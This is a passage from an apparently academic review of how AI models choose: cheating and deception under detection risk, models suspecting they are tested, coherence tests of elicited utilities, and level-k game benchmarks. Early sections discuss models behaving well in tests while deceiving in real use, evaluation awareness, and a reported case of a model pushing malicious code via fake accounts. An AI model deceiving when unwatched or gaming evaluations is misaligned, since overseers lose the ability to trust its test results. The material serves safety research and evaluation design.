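*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the comment on Gray Swan's results that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a sign of worse behaviour when the stakes are higher. Whether that follows depends on how the model chooses. A maximiser that cheats for small rewards will cheat for large ones if the detection probability and the ratios between the payoffs stay the same. With a logit chooser, the inference can fail. At a detection probability of 0.35 and λ =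 0.2, making all the payoffs ten times larger lowers the deception rate from 43% to 5%, because cheating is a mistake there and a logit chooser makes large mistakes less often. At a detection probability of 0.25, cheating has the higher expected payoff, and the same change raises the rate from 57% to 95%. For a resource-rational cheat, the effort of deceiving matters less when the stakes are high, so the warning is justified unless the low-stakes cheating was a way to save effort. If overseers inspect important work more closely, a level-k cheat that expects this may behave well on that work. Anyone forecasting high-stakes behaviour from low-stakes cheating therefore needs to state whether the cheating had a higher expected payoff than honesty.

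### Models that suspect a test

Deceptive alignment requires, among other abilities, that a model can detect when it is being watched, and recent models often consider this without being prompted. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites about 29% of transcripts for the older Mythos Preview. The two figures come from different tests and use different measures, so they don't establish a trend.

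A model's suspicion that it is being tested is dangerous when it tracks the truth, because the model can then behave well in tests and deceive in real use. Suppose again that the detection probability is 0.5 in tests and 0.1 in ordinary use. A maximiser that thinks it is in a test with probability *t* expects detection with probability 0.1 + 0.4t, and it stays honest when *t* is above one-half. A model that always suspects a test, even when it is working for real users, would therefore behave well everywhere. But if a model flagged 96% of tests and only 10% of real tasks as tests, and deceived whenever it flagged nothing, it would deceive in 4% of tests and 90% of real tasks.

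The 96% figure covers only tests, and its significance depends on the matching figure for ordinary use. In the shutdown experiments described earlier, two models judged transcripts from real use to be evaluations with an average probability of 0.81, which suggests that telling tests from real use is still difficult, at least from a transcript.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes affects what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites an Anthropic audit that used tools for reading a model's internal states. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the audit linked the model's sense of being in a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

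Suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. Deceptive alignment predicts that the model behaves better, because it expects someone to punish misconduct. But Mythos 5's attacks accompanied the thought that its victims weren't real, and a model that thinks this has less reason to hold back. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the same kind of exercise because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. An experiment that changed only the model's belief about being in a test would help to settle this.

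Until someone does that, good and bad results deserve different treatment. If a model behaves well while suspecting a test, it may be honest or may be waiting to misbehave. Bad behaviour is informative whether or not the model suspects a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count it as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

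## Testing whether a language model's preferences are coherent

The arguments about power-seeking and deception assume that an AI system has goals, which for a maximiser means a utility function. Since 2025, researchers have looked for such functions in language models by asking the models to choose between outcomes and checking whether their answers to different questions fit together. If training pushes systems towards coherence, as the repaired coherence argument predicts, more capable models should do better on these tests. The tests don't measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs, which a later section covers.

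### From forced choices to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. The model had to choose the state it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". Since 500 states make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm picked the comparisons likely to be most informative. Each selected pair appeared in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

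The next step is to give each outcome a number. Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of outcome *o* as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices, and these means are the elicited utilities. The formula behaves much like quantal response.

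The researchers then use the fitted utilities to predict the model's choices in pairs they had left out of the fitting. If the predictions are accurate, a single scale summarises the model's answers well.

In the last step, the model compares lotteries, such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", with other outcomes, and each lottery gets its own fitted utility. If $100 has a utility of 1.2 and $0 has −0.8, an expected-utility maximiser should value this lottery at 0.2. A model could rank every outcome consistently and still fail this test, because the distances between elicited utilities come from how often the model picks each option, whereas the distances in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory come from choices between gambles.

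Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with capability, measured by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. In more capable models, the fitted utilities predicted unseen choices better, and the value of a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes. The lottery result also held when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the result of an election. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed preference cycles, compared with 25% for random answers. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

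One of the disturbing results was that GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o was never asked to make that trade. The ratio comes from fitting a curve of the form U(N) = a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country, then finding which numbers had equal utility. A logarithmic curve turns modest differences in utility into large ratios. If *a* is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 in *b* becomes a factor of ten. The fitted curves do imply the ratio, but how much we can learn about GPT-4o from it depends on whether the curves describe anything beyond its answers to these questions.

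### When the order, the menu or the role changes

Coherent preferences should be easier to find in choices between investments, because each option comes with numbers to compare. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models answered with a single token, without reasoning first.

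To give a single-token answer, a language model computes a score for every possible next token and then picks each one with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. If the scores are utilities, this is the logit rule for quantal response with precision λ = 1/τ. That doesn't make the model a quantal responder in any useful sense, because the scores could depend on the letter "A" as much as on the investment it stands for.

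The label and position of an option affected the models' choices. When both options were the same investment, Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet gave nearly all the probability to one of the two labels. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias from their other tests by presenting each menu in both orders. After that correction, every model favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to 1.000 for eleven of the models, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

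The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom. Under the logit rule, adding an investment that is worse than both A and B should not change the odds of choosing A over B, because those odds depend only on the utilities of A and B. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. If every menu had produced the average score, the odds would have changed by a factor of about 15 for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama.

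These scores exaggerate the difference between the two models, because Gemma's choices respond about 38 times as strongly to a given difference in utility. In terms of expected return, the shift is roughly 1.8 percentage points for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama, so Llama is less stable by that measure. Shifts of this size seldom reverse a clear preference, but they can decide a close one. They are therefore a bigger problem for an analyst who assumes quantal response with fixed utilities than for one who assumes a maximiser. A value of λ fitted to choices between two options may not apply to choices among three.

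Any rule that scores each investment separately will produce transitive choices, and such a rule is easy to find when it only has to combine two numbers, but harder to find for moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. Each set contained one violation of each of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care, which made 21 pairs. The researchers tested each model at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which produced 60 sets of choices. They read the choice probabilities from the models' scores for the first token.

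In 36 of the 60 sets, the violations the model favoured in each pair were consistent with a single ranking. Choosing by coin toss would produce a consistent ranking in only 0.24% of sets. The model favoured the higher-ranked violation with at least 90% probability in every pair in only 8 sets.

Reversing the order of presentation changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. In one of them, Grok's ranking of physical harm fell from worst to second-least bad. A tendency to choose the first option can alone produce a perfectly transitive ranking. If the experimenter always shows loyalty before fairness and fairness before liberty, a model with this tendency will rank them in that order, and reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking. So a transitive ranking from one order of presentation is weak evidence that the model is weighing the options.

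Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might be drawing at random from several rankings. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed. Choices that follow either the logit rule with fixed utilities or the model behind elicited utilities must pass this test, so the other 47 sets strictly contradict both. But the contradiction may be slight. For example, a language model that picks A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time and A over C 97% of the time fails by one percentage point, and a fitted utility function could still approximate its choices well.

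Four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test when each model's twelve sets were averaged. Their rankings were also nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Gemini's averages passed the mixture test even though none of its individual sets had. The standard procedure also averages over the two orders of presentation, so part of the measured coherence may come from the averaging. Averaging is useful because it cancels a bias unrelated to the outcomes. But a model in use makes each decision once, with the options in one order, and a utility function fitted to averages may not predict that decision.

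Both of these studies tested models without reasoning, whereas many AI agents reason before they act. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and found that models that reason before answering comply more often. However, in the tests of continuity and independence, the researchers told the models to maximise their monetary gain. One question offered a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with probability *p* and $10 otherwise, with *p* rising from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. Switching to the gamble once, at 50%, shows that a model can calculate an expected value when told to, but not that it wants money. The completeness test counts an answer of "incomparable" as a violation, so Thornley's agents with preferential gaps would fail it however well they avoided losses.

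On some other tasks in *Sparks of Rationality*, which set no objective, Qwen3 4B was nearly risk-neutral when it reasoned before answering. Every model in Buchanan and Foster's study was risk-averse. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast raises the possibility that a model's elicited utilities depend on whether it reasons first. The role a model is told to play also matters, since Qwen3 almost never gambled, whatever the odds, when Tak and colleagues told it to act frightened.

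*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) recommends giving a model one role for each batch of questions and testing its consistency within that role. This avoids counting reasonable differences between roles as incoherence, since a cautious accountant and a gambler should be expected to choose differently. But an argument that relies on a goal attributed to a system to predict what it will do after deployment also needs evidence that the goal persists across roles, because users will give the system many of them.

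### Improving an outcome one step at a time

Predicting unseen pairs is easier than it sounds, because the outcomes in them also appear in other pairs. With 150 outcomes there are 11,175 pairs, so leaving out 5% still leaves enough comparisons to place every outcome on the scale. A harder test is whether the model's preferences extend sensibly to outcomes that differ slightly from one another.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and built a seven-step ladder around each, with the original outcome in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Each ladder varied the quality of a single feature but not its quantity, so a poor generator might become an excellent one but never five generators. They discarded ladders whose order was doubtful, which left 100. Models compared every step with the same 30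 unrelated statements, 20 times each. Against any given statement, a coherent model should choose a better version of the outcome at least as often as a worse one.

On average, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences never fell, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 models and settings. Yet when models compared two steps of the same sequence directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. A model whose sequence falls may therefore prefer an improved version of A to A, and A to B, but B to the improved version of A, which is a cycle.

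This seems to conflict with the finding that cycles make up less than 1% of triples in large models. The results probably differ partly because triples drawn at random from 500 varied outcomes seldom contain outcomes that the model values almost equally, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close by design. A single fall also fails the whole sequence, so even a low error rate per step fails many sequences. If each of the six steps went the wrong way 8.3% of the time, independently of the others, 59.5% of sequences would pass.

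The scoring is too strict on a chooser that is coherent but noisy. If its true choice rates on two neighbouring steps were 50% and 55%, the observed rate would fall from the first step to the second about 32% of the time, given 20 independent trials of each. Ajayi and colleagues removed much of this noise by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always gives its most likely token. The scoring is also too lenient, because a sequence that never changes counts as a pass, and a model that rejected every version of every outcome would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average choice rate barely rose from the bottom of the ladders to the top, so some of its apparent coherence may be insensitivity.

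Coherence by this measure didn't rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% from smallest to largest, and with reasoning they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Reasoning raised all three of these scores but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Three sizes of one model are weak evidence against the trend Mazeika and colleagues found across 23 models, especially because the score rewards insensitivity. Andrews describes the strength of that trend as contested, which seems right.

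### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

A model could pass every test so far by giving consistent answers to questions. The power-seeking and deception arguments apply only if its preferences also affect what it does when nobody is asking about them.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first elicited each model's utilities in four areas: political policies, and saving the lives of people of various religions, people of various countries, or animals of various species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area. Saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer. Models therefore seem to handle changes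 of quantity much better than the changes of quality in Ajayi and colleagues' ladders.

Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman paired prompts that were identical except for the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. There were 75 pairs for every combination of model, task and area, or 8,400 in all.

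Three other language models judged which of the two texts was better. They saw the task but not the promised outcome, and they judged each pair in both orders. The majority verdict determined the winner, and Zhou and Ackerman excluded ties from the win rates. They used the same method for three comparisons that didn't use the elicited utilities. One added an instruction to try hard, one told the model that it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled", and one compared a harmful outcome with a competition that had no prize.

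| Share of untied comparisons won by | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against dispreferred | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard, against none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class", against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

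The 95% confidence interval for the preferred outcome runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. The top of that range is 3.6 points above chance, about an eighth of the effect of telling the model to try hard. The preferred outcome had no statistically reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the instruction to try hard had one in 25 of them. In the main comparison, the judges judged neither text better in 54% of the pairs.

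Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. If the differences in utility had been too small to matter, larger differences should have produced more wins, but there was no reliable trend. If the models had already been doing their best, telling them to try hard would not have helped, but it did. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5% when offered a dispreferred one and 57.3% when offered nothing.

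### What the null result leaves open

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, since a language model has little reason to think that a well-written essay will save a thousand people from a terminal illness. Zhou and Ackerman didn't directly check whether their models believed this.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the probability the model gives to the reward being real, Δp the increase in its chance of winning if it tries harder, *u* the value of the reward and *c* the cost of the effort. Trying harder is worthwhile when

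q · Δp · u > c

Suppose Δp is 0.1 and *c* is 1. Extra effort is then worthwhile for a reward worth 100 if *q* is above 10%, and for a reward worth 20 if *q* is above 50%. The two rewards lead to different behaviour only when *q* is between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, the model would try hard in both cases. But texts written for preferred outcomes were no better than ordinary texts, even though telling the models to try hard did produce better ones. Below 10%, the model wouldn't try harder in either case, which fits the results. The results are therefore consistent with a maximiser that thought the competition was fictional.

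The best evidence against this explanation is that harmful outcomes made the writing worse, so the models didn't simply ignore the text about the prize. But a model can react to harmful text without believing that the outcome it describes will happen. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a weaker version of that reaction could make an essay worse, even though Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before the comparison.

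Even if models doubt that the reward is real, that doesn't justify treating the elicited utilities as goals, because the original choices were hypothetical too. If models treat both the questions and the competition as fiction, the utilities describe how they answer questions about fictional outcomes. Treating the utilities as goals still requires finding a situation in which they guide action.

The win rate for responses written with the instruction to try hard shows that the models could write better and that the judges could notice, but it may have little to do with motivation. A model may treat the instruction as a request for longer and more elaborate text. Incident reports grew by about 66 words on average when the instruction was included.

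Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable if the fear is that a model will secretly work harder for ends it favours, but less reassuring when the model chooses between outcomes directly. A model that ranks lives by nationality could do harm if asked to allocate medical aid, even if no prize would make it write a better essay. Zhou and Ackerman cite related 2026 work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences may therefore affect what a model recommends more than how hard it works.

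The outcomes in the competition also concerned other people and animals. None of the outcomes offered the model longer operation, more computing power or protection from retraining, which a system would want according to the arguments about AI risk. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and the models they did test wrote single texts instead of carrying out long tasks.

### What a coherence test should include

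Andrews explains that once a model has passed a complete test of this kind, some objective fits its choices, and no further analysis of the same choices can show the model to be irrational. But passing doesn't identify the objective or guarantee that it will fit the model's next choice. A test meant to support an assumption about goals therefore has to include choices that weren't used to fit the objective.

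A coherence test should include outcomes that weren't used in the fitting, some of them close in value, and should report results for each order, wording and role separately before averaging them. If rewording a problem changes the answer, Andrews would count that as a violation. The prompt shouldn't supply the objective, and the model should be able to say that it can't rank two options. The size of the violations matters as well as their number, because a model that wastes 0.3% of its budget through inconsistent choices is close to a maximiser for most purposes, unlike one that wastes 30%.

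A test should ask about the outcomes that appear in the argument. Mazeika and colleagues asked about some of these. They found that larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion and to outcomes in which their own preferences had changed, especially preferences they held more firmly. They caution that the aversion to changed preferences doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. These results are evidence about stated preferences, the same kind of preferences that did not improve the essays.

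A system that fails a coherence test can still be unsafe. For example, a model with inconsistent views on religion and investment could still reliably choose to keep running.

The most useful addition would be a test of whether a model acts on its elicited preferences when doing so puts something else it values at risk. Suppose a model's elicited utilities are 1 for finishing a task, 0 for failing it and 0.4 for an extra hour of operation, and that these values add up. If the model maximises expected utility, it should accept up to a 40% risk of failing the task in exchange for the hour. An experimenter could offer this trade during real work and vary the risk, after first showing the model that such offers are honoured. If the model never took the hour, or took it whatever the risk, its elicited utilities would be a poor guide to its goals. If it stopped taking the hour at around 40%, and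 did so under different instructions and in different roles, a utility function fitted to its answers would have predicted its behaviour.

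## Measuring how deeply language models reason about other players

A system with stable goals may still fail to consider what others will do. In the deception game described earlier, whether the AI deceived depended on its level, so an analyst who applies level-k reasoning to an AI system needs an estimate of *k*. Researchers estimate *k* by having language models play games. In *CHBench*, Liu and colleagues fitted a level-k model to the choices of six language models from 2024 and found average levels between 0.66 and 1.13. In an experiment from August 2026, models followed chains of up to ten steps. Newer models are more capable, but the result also depends on the game and on what the experimenters say about the opponent.

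### What familiar games hide

A model that answers 22 in the guessing game may have reasoned two steps ahead, or it may have learned the answer from one of the many texts reporting that people often choose about 22.

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that plays textbook games perfectly, on random games without familiar names. Each game was shown as a table of payoffs in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and the model had to say how often each player should choose each action. Its best of four attempts came close to equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Always picking the action with the best worst case would have succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28%. Giving the model three solved examples cut its success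 rate in two-action games to 10%. Some of the drop from textbook games must come from the harder task, since working out exact frequencies takes more arithmetic than naming an action.

Another way to detect recall is to change a game's payoffs so that the remembered answer loses points. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often turn down offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so the responder should have refused any offer under 40. Of twelve open-weight models, only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason, set its threshold at 40. Qwen3 32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing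 7 and 3 points. It seems to have applied the human threshold from the normal game, which makes no sense with the new payoffs.

Disguising a known game is a weaker check. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports on models that played known games under new descriptions with the same structure. Most played about as well as they had under the original ones, but their reasoning often named the hidden game, so they could still have drawn on what they had read about it. Recall can't fully explain how the models played, though, because some of them lost at tic-tac-toe, which must appear many times in their training data.

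A game can also mislead when nobody has memorised it, because different depths of reasoning may lead to the same action. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, show this with a bargaining game adapted from an earlier study. Two players each claim part of a pool at the same moment, and each gets its claim only if the two claims fit together. Suppose the pool is 10 coins and a level-0 player claims 7. The best response is to claim whatever is left, so level 1 claims 3. Level 2 expects a claim of 3 and claims 7. In general, if the pool is *q* and level 0 claims *s*,

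a(2) = q − a(1) = q − (q − s) = s = a(0)

An observer who sees a claim of 7 can't tell whether the player thought two steps ahead or didn't think about the other player at all. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a level 3 player makes the same claim as a level 1 player, and the pattern continues at higher levels.

In a game with only two actions, players' choices can distinguish at most two levels of reasoning. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the games in *CHBench*, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so every level from 1 upwards defects. Low estimates from such games are therefore weak evidence that the models can't reason more deeply.

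### Giving every depth its own action

Zhang and Sarkar require that no two levels up to some maximum *K* choose the same action, a condition they call level-K distinguishability. A game with finitely many actions can't meet this condition for every *K*, because the sequence of best responses must eventually repeat. Zhang and Sarkar adapted three known games to meet it up to level 10 and built a new one, Ring 11–20, that meets it up to level 9.

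In Ring 11–20, five players sit in a circle and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20. Each player scores its number in points. It gets 10 more if its number is exactly 3 below its left neighbour's, and 3 more if its number is exactly 7 above its right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and takes 20. A player at any higher level assumes both neighbours are one level lower.

| Level | Expects neighbours to choose | Going 3 below pays | Going 7 above pays | Choosing 20 pays | Chooses |
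|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 17 + 10 = 27 | not possible | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 + 10 = 24 | not possible | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 + 10 = 21 | not possible | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 20 | 18 |

The sequence continues 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 and then returns to 20. The jump at level 4 is useful because a model that spotted the pattern "subtract 3" would choose 8 there, which no level chooses. The other three games lack this check because their sequences move by a constant step almost throughout. In the modified 11–20 game, players choose from 50 to 70 and earn a large bonus for choosing exactly 2 below the opponent. The sequence is 70, 68, 66 and so on, so a model could get the right answer at level 9 with one multiplication.

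### When the model knows its opponent's level, and when it has to infer it

Four models played against opponents from level 0 to level 9, so the correct depth of reasoning ranged from 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices, which the experimenters had generated by quantal response. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, using the least noisy of three sets of past choices.

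| Game | Sonnet 4.6, told the level | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, told the level | All four, inferring it from past play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49% | 88.5–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 87.5–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand | 49% | 83.5–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

The three models in the middle column usually reasoned to the exact depth, even in the ring game, where they could not just extend a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one level at least 91% of the time in every game. Beyond level 4 it tended to stop one step short, though the steps it wrote out were correct best responses.

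This may have more to do with the wording of the prompts than with depth of reasoning. The prompts described opponents up to level 3 in ordinary sentences and labelled the rest by number, as in "Level 5", so the wording changed at the point where Sonnet began to fall short. A model that took the label as its own level, instead of its opponent's, would make this mistake. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations.

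The low scores for inferring the level need more careful interpretation. In the Nash demand game, each player demands between 1 and 20 points and gets the full demand if the two sum to 20 or less. If they sum to more, the lower demand still earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing. A level-1 opponent typically demands 19, so the marking scheme counts only 18 as correct. But the opponent in the record is noisy and demands 19 only about 41% of the time. Against this opponent, 18 earns about 5.9 points on average and 15 earns about 10.5, so a model that answered 15 would have scored zero despite giving a better reply than 18.

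The all-pay auction has the same problem on a smaller scale. Both players pay their bids, and the higher bid wins 12. Against a noisy level-1 opponent, a bid of 3 earns about 8.1, while the scored answer, 2, earns about 7.4. Between 77% and 90% of answers were within one level of the scored one, which is what we would expect if models bid slightly more to allow for the noise. In the modified 11–20 game, by contrast, the level-1 opponent makes its typical choice about 96% of the time, and the scored answer is the best reply.

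Even there, the scoring is wrong at the deepest level. The answer scored as correct against a level-9 opponent is 50, but in 64 of 80 trials the models chose 70, which Zhang and Sarkar interpret as falling back on level-0 play. Choosing 70 guarantees 70 points, while choosing 50 earns about 68 on average, because this opponent makes its typical choice only about three-quarters of the time. The results therefore show that the models seldom chose what a level-k player would choose against a noise-free opponent in the all-pay auction and the Nash demand game, but not that they are bad at responding to past play.

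Independent evidence suggests that inference from play is hard for language models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models could identify an opponent's type when this took a single step, but did worse when they had to work out the equilibrium for each possible type, estimate the opponent's habits from its moves, and match the two.

### Small models that keep to one depth

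Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reaches a much less favorable conclusion about six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. According to Teo, these models retrieve a depth of reasoning associated with the type of game and stick to it.

In the guessing game, models of each size settled on one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses were spread out. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which counts as level 2 only if level-0 players are assumed to guess 100 instead of 50.

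The other test was a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and can put any number into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24, depending on model size. When Teo told the largest model that it was playing the final round, it still contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the kind of game but not to its position within it.

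These results all come from one model family and two games, and the prompts told the models to respond with only a number, which left them little room to reason. The public goods game also fails Zhang and Sarkar's condition badly. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, so a player who cares only about its own tokens does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Players at every level from 1 upwards therefore contribute nothing in every round. A model that keeps contributing may not have thought about its payoff, or may care about the other players, and we can't tell which from its contributions.

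Other work finds more adaptation between rounds. In *CHBench*, all six models had a higher fitted level when shown the record of earlier rounds. Qwen-max's level rose from 0.68 to 1.15. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models adjusting to their opponents in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments.

An agent can adapt to past rounds without reasoning about the other players. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* that GPT-5 agents mostly extend trends. Their agents decided whether to join a project that became more valuable as more of them joined. When the cost of joining rose steadily, the typical gap from equilibrium fell from 6.2 participants without history to 0.8 with three rounds of it. When the cost jumped up and down, the gap in one sequence stayed above 6. I don't find this decisive. Without history,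 the order of the costs shouldn't matter, yet the gap ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 between sequences, so something else must have varied. Also, if the other agents aren't playing the equilibrium, a good reasoner should pay attention to what they have been doing.

Teo cites a contrary result about last rounds. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including much more capable ones, in ten-round games of cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and stayed above 54% through the ninth, but never cooperated in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation also dropped to zero. Teo suggests that planning for a known last round may appear only in models larger than the ones in the study, which is plausible. But Teo's description of Affonso's models as collapsing to defection at the end is too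 broad, because Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

Last-round behaviour is a poor measure of how deeply a model reasons. Opus may have worked out that defecting would raise its payoff and still chosen to cooperate. Defection can also be a memorised habit. Bin Tareaf found that 3 of 10 models defected in the final round even when the end of the game gave them no incentive to defect.

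### The depth a model can reach and the depth it uses

Zhang and Sarkar's first condition measures how deeply a model can reason about other players. The prompt specifies how deeply the opponent thinks, and the model has to complete the chain of reasoning. Teo's experiments come closer to measuring how deeply a model reasons by default, when nobody mentions levels or asks it to think about the other players. This default depth can be much shallower than the depth the model is capable of.

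In Zhang and Sarkar's second condition, the models were given no description of the opponent. Sonnet 4.6's reasoning mentioned the opponent thinking about Sonnet's own choice in only 6% of trials, compared with 66% for DeepSeek. All four models were more accurate in the trials where they reasoned this way. Sonnet, for example, was 40% accurate in those trials and 19% in the rest. This may be because such reasoning was more common in easier games.

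How deeply a model usually reasons also depends on its opponent. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to play the two-thirds guessing game against humans, against other AI models and against "AI models like you". The opponent affected the guesses of 21 models, whose median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. An analyst who saw only the games against humans would place a typical model in this group at about level 2. Against AIs, 12 of the 21 usually guessed 0, the equilibrium, and the other nine guessed lower than they did against humans but didn't fully reach it.

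Kim takes this as a sign of self-awareness, which goes well beyond the evidence. The guessing game is one of the most written-about games, so a model could have read that people guess around 20 to 35 and that perfectly rational players guess 0. Even so, a model that chooses between two remembered answers depending on its opponent doesn't have one fixed depth of reasoning.

A model's capacity for this reasoning isn't fixed either, because developers can add depth through training or through the software around the model. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) proposed reaching any depth a user wants by chaining model calls, each of which works out the best response to the previous answer. Nie and colleagues trained their small model on games with two and three actions, and its success rate on games with five actions rose from 2% to 61%. A measurement of the bare model may therefore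 be out of date as soon as somebody builds an agent with it.

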